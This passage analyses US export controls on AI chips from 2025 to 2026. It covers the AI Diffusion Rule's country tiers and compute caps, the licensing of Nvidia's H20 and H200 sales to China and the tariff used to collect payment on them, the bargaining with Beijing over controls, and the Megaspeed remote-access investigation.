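Restricting chip sales region by region did not end smuggling. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that after BIS restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, with Malaysia and Thailand among the hotspots. If Washington restricted those countries too, the smugglers would probably move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. The worldwide licence requirement was meant to stop them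 from shifting to unrestricted countries.

Apart from smuggling, officials worried that a government hosting the largest data centres could gain control over the most capable AI models. The Gulf states had the money and energy to build very large ones. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. But the Biden administration also wanted the world to run on American AI. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the government had to protect the American lead and spread the benefits of American AI, including through data centres abroad, according to Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025).

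### Three groups of countries

BIS began with a licence requirement for every destination and then wrote exceptions to it. Because TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to shipments anywhere in the world. The treatment of a sale depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters:

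- The favoured group was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Companies from these places could receive chips there without a licence once they had certified how they would use them.
- For Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, BIS kept its presumption of denial.
- Everyone else was in the middle group, where BIS limited how much computing power buyers could get. It had about 120 countries, among them India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland.

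A company could not change its group by building data centres in another country. An Indian cloud company with a data centre in Germany, for example, could not use the exception for the favoured group.

### The caps on computing power

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP). The H100's TPP is 15,832, the same as the H800's. Each middle-group country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million under licence between 2025 and 2027, which gives:

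790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, rounds this to 50,000. Newer chips with twice the TPP would have used up the cap twice as fast.

The table lists the main limits for buyers from the middle group. It follows the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies.

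| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Licences under the country cap | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gave Washington assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

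Under the rule, an Indian cloud company that wanted chips for a data centre in India in late 2025 could have bought 1,500 H100s without a licence. An order for 20,000 would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed approval as long as there was room under India's cap, though that order alone would have used 40 percent of the cap. An order for 80,000 would have exceeded the cap, and BIS's policy was to refuse such orders. The company would then have had to become an approved national operator, which could have had nearly 100,000 H100s in India by the end of 2025. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for approved operators did not count towards the country's cap.

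The caps were therefore looser than they looked, at least for companies that could get approval, but the requirements were demanding. An operator had to meet the American government's strictest cloud security standard for unclassified data, vet its staff and have no ties to the militaries of China or other embargoed countries. It also had to show that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby servers. BIS also banned windows in the server rooms. Operators had to end their dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, and their governments needed an arrangement with Washington. These conditions let the United States use access to Nvidia's chips to draw other countries away from Chinese suppliers.

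Cloud companies from the favoured group could apply for a single approval covering all countries outside the embargoed group. They could place up to 25 percent of their AI computing power in the middle group, but no more than 7 percent in any one of its countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, including no more than 70,000 in India.

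### The first control on model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The January 2025 rule was the first to put weights under export control. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Licence applications for companies based outside the favoured group faced a presumption of denial.

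A middle-group country's cap would not by itself have stopped a company there from training such a model. 50,000 H100s running at their full rated speed on 8-bit numbers can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 12 days. Real training uses only part of that speed, so it might take a month or two. BIS therefore also required approved operators to get permission before training controlled models outside the favoured group or for companies from outside it.

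Developers could still publish their weights freely, and a customer in Brazil could still use a controlled model over the internet. The threshold would also rise if someone published a model more capable than those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS would then control only closed models trained with more operations than it took to match the published one. This was sensible, because a foreign government gains little from stealing a model that is no better than one it can download. It also meant that the control would have covered few or no models whenever open models were close to the best closed ones.

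### Did research shape the rule?

Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported in December 2024 that caps on countries and export controls on AI models were already under consideration inside the government. Sullivan had promised a "new global approach to AI diffusion" before Biden left office. The main elements of the rule therefore predate the best-known outside analysis of it, by Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, which keeps a copy, says Heim published the paper on January 14, 2025, the day after the government announced the rule. Heim told Lawfare that putting it together had taken "a long night". The paper came too late to affect the rule's text, but it explains how the government was using computing power to influence the spread of AI.

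The same is true of CNAS (2025), which endorsed the rule's security aims in April and urged officials to match any revision to what they could enforce. But outside researchers had worked on the underlying problems. Harithas (2025), in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, cites CSIS work on chip smuggling and CSET work on cloud access to computing power, and in 2021 Khan had proposed identity checks for large cloud purchases. This is evidence of the weakest grade. On the dangers of advanced models, BIS cited the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment and a Department of Homeland Security report.

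The career of Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who worked on the rule as a Pentagon official, provides some evidence of middling strength. Horowitz told The Wire China that by late 2024 both parties saw the leakage of American technology to China as the main danger, but he did not credit any study. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who co-wrote the Carnegie analysis of May 2025, had also moved from government to a think tank. AI Frontiers' *Alasdair Phillips-Robins* says he advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on AI and export controls from 2023 to 2025, but does not say that this work included drafting the rule.

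Officials' experience probably shaped the rule more than any paper did. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the rule to the 2023 controls, and the people who handled the licences would have clearly seen the problems those controls left unsolved.

### Would buyers turn to China?

Horowitz described the dilemma behind the rule. Having more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but tighter restrictions leave more of the market to Chinese suppliers. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much of the market that would be.

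Oracle and Nvidia opposed the rule. Ken Glueck, a vice president of Oracle, which runs data centres around the world, wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent "and hand it to the Chinese". He was responding to a draft, and his figure is hard to reconcile with the final text, which set no caps on sales in the United States or to companies from the 18 partners. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", TechTarget reported, and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Nvidia also appealed openly to Trump, praising his first administration's approach.

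The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes broad controls on chips, argued in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that American chipmakers need foreign revenue to pay for their next products, and that the caps would send customers to Chinese firms. ITIF cited analysts who expected Huawei's newest chips to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

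Huawei's chips, however good and cheap, are a threat only if it can make enough of them. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that China could make only around 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed at home. Even if every one had matched an H100 and China had exported them all, they would have equalled the caps of just four middle-group countries. But that summer David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, criticised Biden's officials for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. On Lutnick's figures, Biden's officials were right for 2025. The industry's warning is more convincing over a longer period, because a country that expects Washington to ration its chips has a reason to look for another supplier before it needs one.

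Supporters also argued that the rule would make many sales easier. A senior official told reporters that it would remove long licensing delays even for small orders. That was true for buyers in the Gulf, who had needed licences since 2023 and could now buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without one. The same limit was a new restriction for Indian or Swiss companies, which had not needed licences before.

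India and Israel complained about being in the middle group. The rule also split the European Union, since Germany and France were in the favoured group while Poland, Portugal and much of Eastern Europe were not. The Carnegie paper supported a system of country groups but criticised how BIS had drawn them. It recommended putting the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland in the favoured group, raising India's cap and giving other countries a clear way to move up. Harithas expected middle-group countries to respond by slowly reducing their dependence on American technology. They might also turn to open models, which the weight control did not cover.

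Carnegie also thought one part of the rule was too loose. A smuggler could set up several shell companies and use the small-order exemption for each one. BIS had tried to prevent this by counting purchases by ultimate parent, so ordinary subsidiaries shared one allowance. But ten companies that hid their common owner could still have bought 17,000 H100s a year together. Carnegie proposed lowering each company's limit to about 300 at first.

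### The rule that stayed on the books

The Biden administration had left the decision to its successor. BIS gave the public 120 days to comment, which Horowitz saw as a response to industry's concerns. On May 8, 2025, Sacks wrote on X that the rule "must go", though he accepted that Washington had to stop illegal diversion to China. Five days later BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation and burdened companies. It promised a replacement, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce the rule, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. FDD thought the rule too rigid for American allies but warned that China would probably exploit the gaps its removal left.

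BIS tried to fill part of those gaps with guidance that same month. It warned chip sellers and cloud companies that they could break existing law if they knew, or had reason to know, that their chips would help train AI models for Chinese companies for a prohibited use. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US controls, because Huawei had probably developed them illegally. The second warning discouraged other countries from buying the chips that critics of the diffusion rule had expected them to turn to.

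The Congressional Research Service describes the change as a move from licensing in advance to broader but more reactive enforcement. BIS would have known about a large data centre before the chips arrived if the diffusion rule had been enforced, but under the guidance it had to find out afterwards and show what the seller knew.

### Deals with the Gulf

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead of setting caps for every country. Its July 2025 order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, made it policy to have other countries adopt American AI technology and standards. In November 2025 BIS approved exports of advanced chips to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, and G42, its counterpart in the United Arab Emirates. In return, the two governments reportedly agreed to invest in the United States and to accept cybersecurity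 measures and other safeguards against Chinese access.

These terms resemble the diffusion rule's requirements for approved national operators, which also included security measures and an arrangement between governments. Investment in the United States was a new condition. The Carnegie paper had recommended that Washington ask for a further condition, an end to Gulf investment in China's AI and chip industries.

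They had also warned that negotiating country by country would overwhelm the officials responsible. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and G42, and never reached a wider agreement with the Emirates. Trump's officials reached one, but they had fewer people for everything else. The Wire China reported that by September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licence applications, and that approvals had become very slow.

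### The draft of February 2026

BIS returned to the idea of a general rule in February 2026, when it reportedly sent other departments a draft, seen by Reuters, on worldwide exports of AI chips. The draft would have required assurances from the buyer's government for exports of up to 100,000 advanced chips. For 200,000 or more, BIS would have considered whether the country invested in American data centres or gave security guarantees. The Gulf approvals three months earlier may have been the model.

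Reuters described no groups of favoured and less favoured countries in the draft, but the draft again tied large orders to promises from foreign governments. The Commerce Department denied bringing back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Tom's Hardware thought parts of the plan would be even more burdensome. BIS withdrew the draft in March.

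### What survived the repeal

The diffusion rule remained in the published regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it. Companies were unsure whether some parts, especially those that repeated earlier guidance, still applied. BIS removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced new controls on remote access to chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal ended the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. It also replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries.

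BIS kept two parts of the rule. One is an exception that lets private companies receive AI chips without a licence in order to develop, make or store products for customers outside China and the other embargoed countries. Without it, a server maker assembling Nvidia systems in a country covered by the licence requirement would have to apply for a licence even if the finished machines were going to Texas.

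The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan remains subject to American regulations wherever it goes, including countries where no licence is needed to import it. BIS can therefore restrict particular uses of the chip in those countries without first extending its jurisdiction. It did so in the same document for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

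## Nvidia's H20 and H200 and the trade talks with China, 2025–2026

While the Trump administration was making chip deals with the Gulf states, it began to bargain over chip sales to China. It let Nvidia sell two AI chips there, the H20 and H200, in return for a share of the revenue. It tightened other controls when trade talks with Beijing went badly and relaxed them when the talks went well.

### How the two chips became legal to sell

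In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just under the October 2023 limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS initially rejected Nvidia's application. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the decision, and in August BIS approved the H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308. In return, the US government was to receive 15 percent of the proceeds. President Trump and Huang reportedly negotiated some of these terms directly.

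On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 percent of the proceeds. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 is almost seven times the H20's and more than three times the level at which the October 2023 rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip.

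The administration did not let Nvidia sell its next generation of chips, Blackwell, in China. BIS reportedly refused a licence in November 2025 for the B30, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Trump had told CBS News that he would not allow the most advanced Blackwells to go to China, which left open whether he would allow weaker ones.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

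The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into the regulations on January 15, 2026. Nvidia still needs a licence for each sale, but under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The figures below come from the makers' published specifications.

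| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS seems to have chosen the computing limit to fit AMD's chip, whose performance is less than 1 percent below it. The memory limit is new, since the October 2023 rule did not cover memory speed.

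The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
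- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, in the United States.
- Total exports of the chip to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of what the company has shipped to American customers for use at home.

The last condition limits Nvidia's shipments of a chip to China to half of what it has shipped to American customers for domestic use since the chip's launch. This is stricter than the limit many accounts describe, which is half of all the chips Nvidia produces. If Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers for domestic use and another 400,000 to Europe, it can send China 400,000, because the European sales do not count. BIS measures the cap in TPP, separately for each product. A chip made only for China would have no American sales and therefore no allowance, so Nvidia cannot use this route to sell another chip like the H20.

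The laboratory checks that the chip's performance matches the license application. This would catch an exporter who shipped a better chip under the H200's name, but it doesn't show who will use the chip in China. BIS relies mainly on what the buyer tells the exporter for that information.

The looser policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre abroad. Alibaba could therefore get a licence to install them in Shanghai, but BIS would normally refuse it one for Malaysia, where American officials could probably inspect the chips more easily.

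### How an import tariff collects the payment

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the company would normally have no reason to send one to the United States on its way to China. As the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out, applications to ship the same chips to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. The detour lets the government charge a tariff:

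1. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings it into the United States for testing.
2. Nvidia pays a 25 percent import duty on the chip's value. Trump imposed this duty on certain advanced chips the day before the BIS rule took effect, through the proclamation in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).
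3. The laboratory certifies the chip, and Nvidia exports it to China.

American data centres do not pay the duty. Trump also exempted chips for research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector in the United States. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the country. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of duty that companies can often claim when they export goods they have imported.

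Nvidia cannot avoid duty on the chips by having them tested in a foreign-trade zone, an area on American soil that the law treats as outside the customs territory. Goods can pass through such a zone to another country duty-free, but BIS requires the laboratory to test the chips within the customs territory.

The duty may bring in less than the 25 percent of proceeds that Trump announced, because it applies to a chip's value at import. If Nvidia declares a chip at $20,000 and sells it for $25,000, the duty is $5,000, or 20 percent of the sale price.

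### The legal objections

The Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports. The Export Control Reform Act also bars BIS from charging a fee to consider or issue a licence. The Congressional Research Service says both provisions may pose problems for the payments, but that much depends on facts still emerging.

The H20 arrangement looks hard to defend under either one. The government approved the exports on the condition that it receive part of the price. Nvidia could not have made the sales without a licence, which weakens any argument that it agreed to pay voluntarily.

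The tariff on the H200 is easier to defend legally because the government charges it on imports, which the Constitution allows. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House justified the tariff by pointing out that the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. That is an odd reason for a tariff that exempts chips used in the United States and applies to chips bound for export. Those chips also enter the country only because BIS requires it.

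A court that looked at the effect of the tariff might therefore treat it as an export tax. The Constitution allows fees for services to exporters, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the ship used. A 25 percent duty has the same weakness because it rises with the value of the chip, even though an expensive chip costs no more to test than a cheap one.

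It is unclear who would bring such a case. Nvidia and AMD pay the duty but have little reason to challenge an arrangement that gives them access to China. In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the revenue sharing. Congress could also settle the matter by banning or authorising such payments.

The payment to the Treasury is also open to objection on policy grounds, because it does not reduce the danger of selling a chip that would help China's military, and there is little security reason to restrict a chip that would not. The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving more licences.

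### Controls as bargaining terms

Chips were one of several things the United States bargained over with China. In May 2025 BIS sent letters to three major suppliers of chip-design software, requiring licences for sales to China. In early July the suppliers announced that the US government had lifted the restrictions, after the two countries had agreed to ease some of their export curbs. Chinese chip designers depend heavily on this software, so long-term restrictions could have seriously harmed them. The restrictions lasted only about six weeks, and mainly gave the designers a reason to find or build alternatives.

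The rule on affiliates, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, followed a similar course. It adds up the shares of all listed owners, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another would pass the 50 percent line and face the same restrictions as its owners.

China responded in October with much wider export controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, they covered rare earths and related equipment, artificial diamond, lithium batteries and graphite for battery electrodes. Foreign buyers had to tell the Chinese government in detail how they would use the goods. Beijing also copied the American approach by claiming authority over trade outside China and adopting its own 50 percent ownership rule. Exports of rare-earth magnets and other covered goods to the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe then slowed sharply, and in some cases almost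 stopped.

In November 2025 the two governments suspended their new rules for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later moved the end of the American suspension from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. According to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026), China separately extended by two months its suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, and of stricter checks on some graphite. Those restrictions could also return in January.

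| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Frees design software, approves the H20 | Raises security concerns about the H20 |
| September 2025 | Issues the affiliates rule | Finds that Nvidia broke antitrust terms |
| October 2025 | | Announces controls on rare earths and other goods |
| November 2025 | Suspends the affiliates rule | Suspends the October controls |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Approves the H200 | Sets up its own approval system for buying it |
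| October–November 2026 | Extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 | Proposes controls on 23 AI technologies, extends its suspension on some minerals |

The 23 technologies in China's October 2026 draft include large AI models, software agents and some designs for AI and memory chips. China had mostly used export controls to withhold raw materials, so the draft is a move towards protecting its own advanced technology, much as the United States does.

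The truce also affected controls that were not formally part of it. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration held back some actions against China to help reach a deal. BIS appears to have added no Chinese firms to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 23, 2026, when it listed seven entities, several with ties to Alibaba or the data-centre company Megaspeed. During that time, a Chinese company that moved its business to an unlisted firm faced neither a new listing nor the affiliates rule.

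Former officials criticized the administration for negotiating over security controls, which Washington had previously refused to do. They worry that Beijing now has a reason to create new restrictions whenever it wants an American one removed. The administration could reply that it had little choice, because American manufacturers could not quickly replace Chinese rare earths. Both points are fair. In 2021 Khan had judged drastic Chinese action on such materials unlikely, and few earlier plans for chip controls included preparations for it.

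### China's limits on buying American chips

To sell its chips in China, Nvidia needed China's acceptance as well as American approval. In July 2025 China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20, and in September it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. That month China's market regulator also found that Nvidia had broken the terms of the regulator's 2020 approval of its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The terms required Nvidia to treat Chinese customers like others, and the regulator charged that it had sold them degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with American law, so it had little chance of satisfying both governments.

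Some analysts saw these actions as pressure on Nvidia to offer better chips. If so, the pressure may have worked, since Trump approved the H200 three months later. China then set up its own licensing system to decide which companies could buy which chips, and how many. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline quoted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

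Deliveries of the H200 were slow to start. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip but that none had received any. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 chips each, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026).

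Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026. It then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The 25 percent duty on those sales would be at most about $600 million.

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing's permission. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion of revenue. Even if those chips had produced all of it, they would have sold for an average of $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate is too high.

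Beijing has been more interested in a chip that may not need an American licence. In September 2026 Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, which it markets for office workstations but can also handle AI work. The October 2023 rule is looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so it may be unclear whether the RTX Pro 5500 needs a licence. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered up to three million of the chips while Chinese regulators were still considering whether to allow the purchases.

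China has also asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips. Meanwhile, it requires companies building or expanding chip factories to buy at least half of their tools from Chinese suppliers. China wants access to foreign goods it cannot yet make, while protecting its market for those it can.

### Who decided

In 2022, the National Security Council staff led the work on the chip controls, and Biden settled the argument with the Treasury. That staff was much weaker in 2025. Trump dismissed David Feith, its senior director for technology and national security, in April, and the White House put more than 100 Council employees on leave in May. BIS also lost many of its licensing and policy staff that year.

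Huang could therefore take his case directly to the president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, publicly defended the H20 sales in July 2025, saying that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Sacks supplied much of the strategic argument for selling. Trump made the final decisions and announced the H200 terms himself, more than a month before BIS published a rule.

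Other departments still had some influence over individual licences. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the State Department was holding up H200 approvals because it wanted confirmation that the Chinese military would not use the chips. Kessler, by contrast, pressured staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. BIS maintains that several agencies take part in its decisions, which can be true even if its leadership had already made clear what answer it wanted.

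### The licence records

Congress had trouble finding out what BIS was approving. Senior Democrats on the relevant committees asked for the H200 licensing information in December 2025. On November 19, 2026, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, published records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications from December 2025 to May 2026. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps such data confidential but allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest.

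Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about one in four, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips had been H200s, their combined computing power would have been more than 17 times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a country such as India under its basic three-year cap. To ship them all within the 50 percent limit, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to supply almost 1.8 million of the same chips to American users.

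The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said it was "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China.

His percentage is right for approvals, but the records do not show that the chips arrived. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11. The Pentagon added some of the companies to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. That list also differs from the BIS list of military end users, so being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself disqualify a buyer under the January rule. Still, the rule excludes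 military users, and the Pentagon's view of a company seems highly relevant to whether it is one.

Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that were "fake companies" and suspected fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Mast did not know whether BIS had approved sales involving them. Nvidia replied that the reviews had taken more than half a year and that its limited shipments were legal.

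Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the one-in-four approval rate suggested BIS was not accepting everything. But a company that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to ask for more than it needs, so the rate is weak evidence of how carefully officials looked at each buyer.

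Members of both parties have proposed to limit the administration's discretion. One pair of bills, H.R. 6875 and S. 4456, would put key parts of the 2022 and 2023 chip rules into law. A recent statute already requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its licensing decisions.

### Should the United States sell China older chips?

Nvidia and Sacks argue that China will have AI chips anyway and that America is better off if Nvidia supplies them. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so sales now could keep Chinese companies on American technology for years. Those sales would also take revenue that Huawei could otherwise use to improve its own products. Kessler said when announcing the January rule that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

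Opponents argue that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and researchers at RAND published estimates of how much exports would narrow the American lead. In July 2025 a group of former officials and other specialists had already urged Lutnick to stop the H20 sales, partly because the chip runs trained models so well.

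The dispute depends largely on whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's supply. In June 2025 Kessler told lawmakers that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS then approved more than four times that many American chips in six months. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, as seems likely when supply is so short, Nvidia's sales take little business from it and mostly give Chinese companies computing power they would not otherwise have.

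The case for selling is stronger over the long term, because Chinese companies might still prefer Nvidia once China can make enough chips, if their software depended on it. Beijing's import licences make this less likely, since they let it admit American chips while Chinese ones are scarce and block them when Huawei catches up. The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics expect any dependence to be short-lived for this reason.

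Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 gives Sacks some support, since it suggests that Chinese officials also think American chips would slow their domestic industry. But his strategy of keeping China dependent on Nvidia has not yet been tested much, because it requires large and regular sales and China has allowed only small ones.

In its rule, BIS argued that H200 exports would not reduce supplies for American customers or help China make advanced chips. It did not discuss how much the H200 would help China develop AI, which was the main concern of people who opposed the exports.

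### Did the research change the terms?

There is no good evidence that outside research shaped these decisions. BIS cited no outside study in the January 2026 rule, and Trump approved both the H20 and the H200 over the objections of researchers who had tried to measure the risk. BIS set the rule's limits on computing power and memory bandwidth just high enough to admit the H200, which Trump had already approved, and AMD's equivalent, so even these technical limits don't show that research shaped the rule.

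The continued ban on Blackwell chips is closer to what the researchers wanted. Some of them had also published estimates about Blackwell sales, which may have helped officials who opposed those sales. But no official has credited them, and the ban also fits Lutnick's position that China should get only older products.

Some of the conditions more likely came from a proposal in Congress. In 2025 senators drafted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have required exporters to offer advanced chips to American buyers first and certify that they had no backlog of American orders. The January rule has no right of first refusal, but its requirement that exports not delay American orders closely resembles the proposed backlog condition. Resemblance is still the weakest grade of evidence, and BIS could have borrowed the idea to weaken the case for a stricter law.

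## Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026 on remote access

While BIS was approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to companies in China, Chinese companies could also use American AI chips without importing them. A company in Beijing could rent 2,000 Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there, train a model and download it. It could also rent Blackwell chips, which the Trump administration would not let Nvidia sell in China. Since November 19, 2026, many such rentals have needed an American licence.

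### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Export controls mostly cover goods, software and technical data that cross a border, and a customer who rents a chip over the internet receives none of these. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. Both opinions came before the large AI models that made rented chips so valuable.

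Selling a controlled chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore required a licence, but the subsidiary could rent the same chip without one from an operator with no Chinese parent. BIS's guidance of May 2025 narrowed this gap only slightly, because it concerned AI models for prohibited uses, such as weapons.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi AI models, has reportedly used American chips in Thailand. If it rented them from an independent operator, the arrangement was probably legal at the time. If Moonshot or a company it controlled had bought them, the seller would have needed a licence.

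### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly supplied about $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to data centres used by Chinese firms. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. These figures are not evidence of a crime, because renting chips to Chinese customers was generally legal, though shipping them to China required a licence. Nvidia would also have needed licences if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

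The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the main steps of their investigation in a joint statement published on November 17 (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

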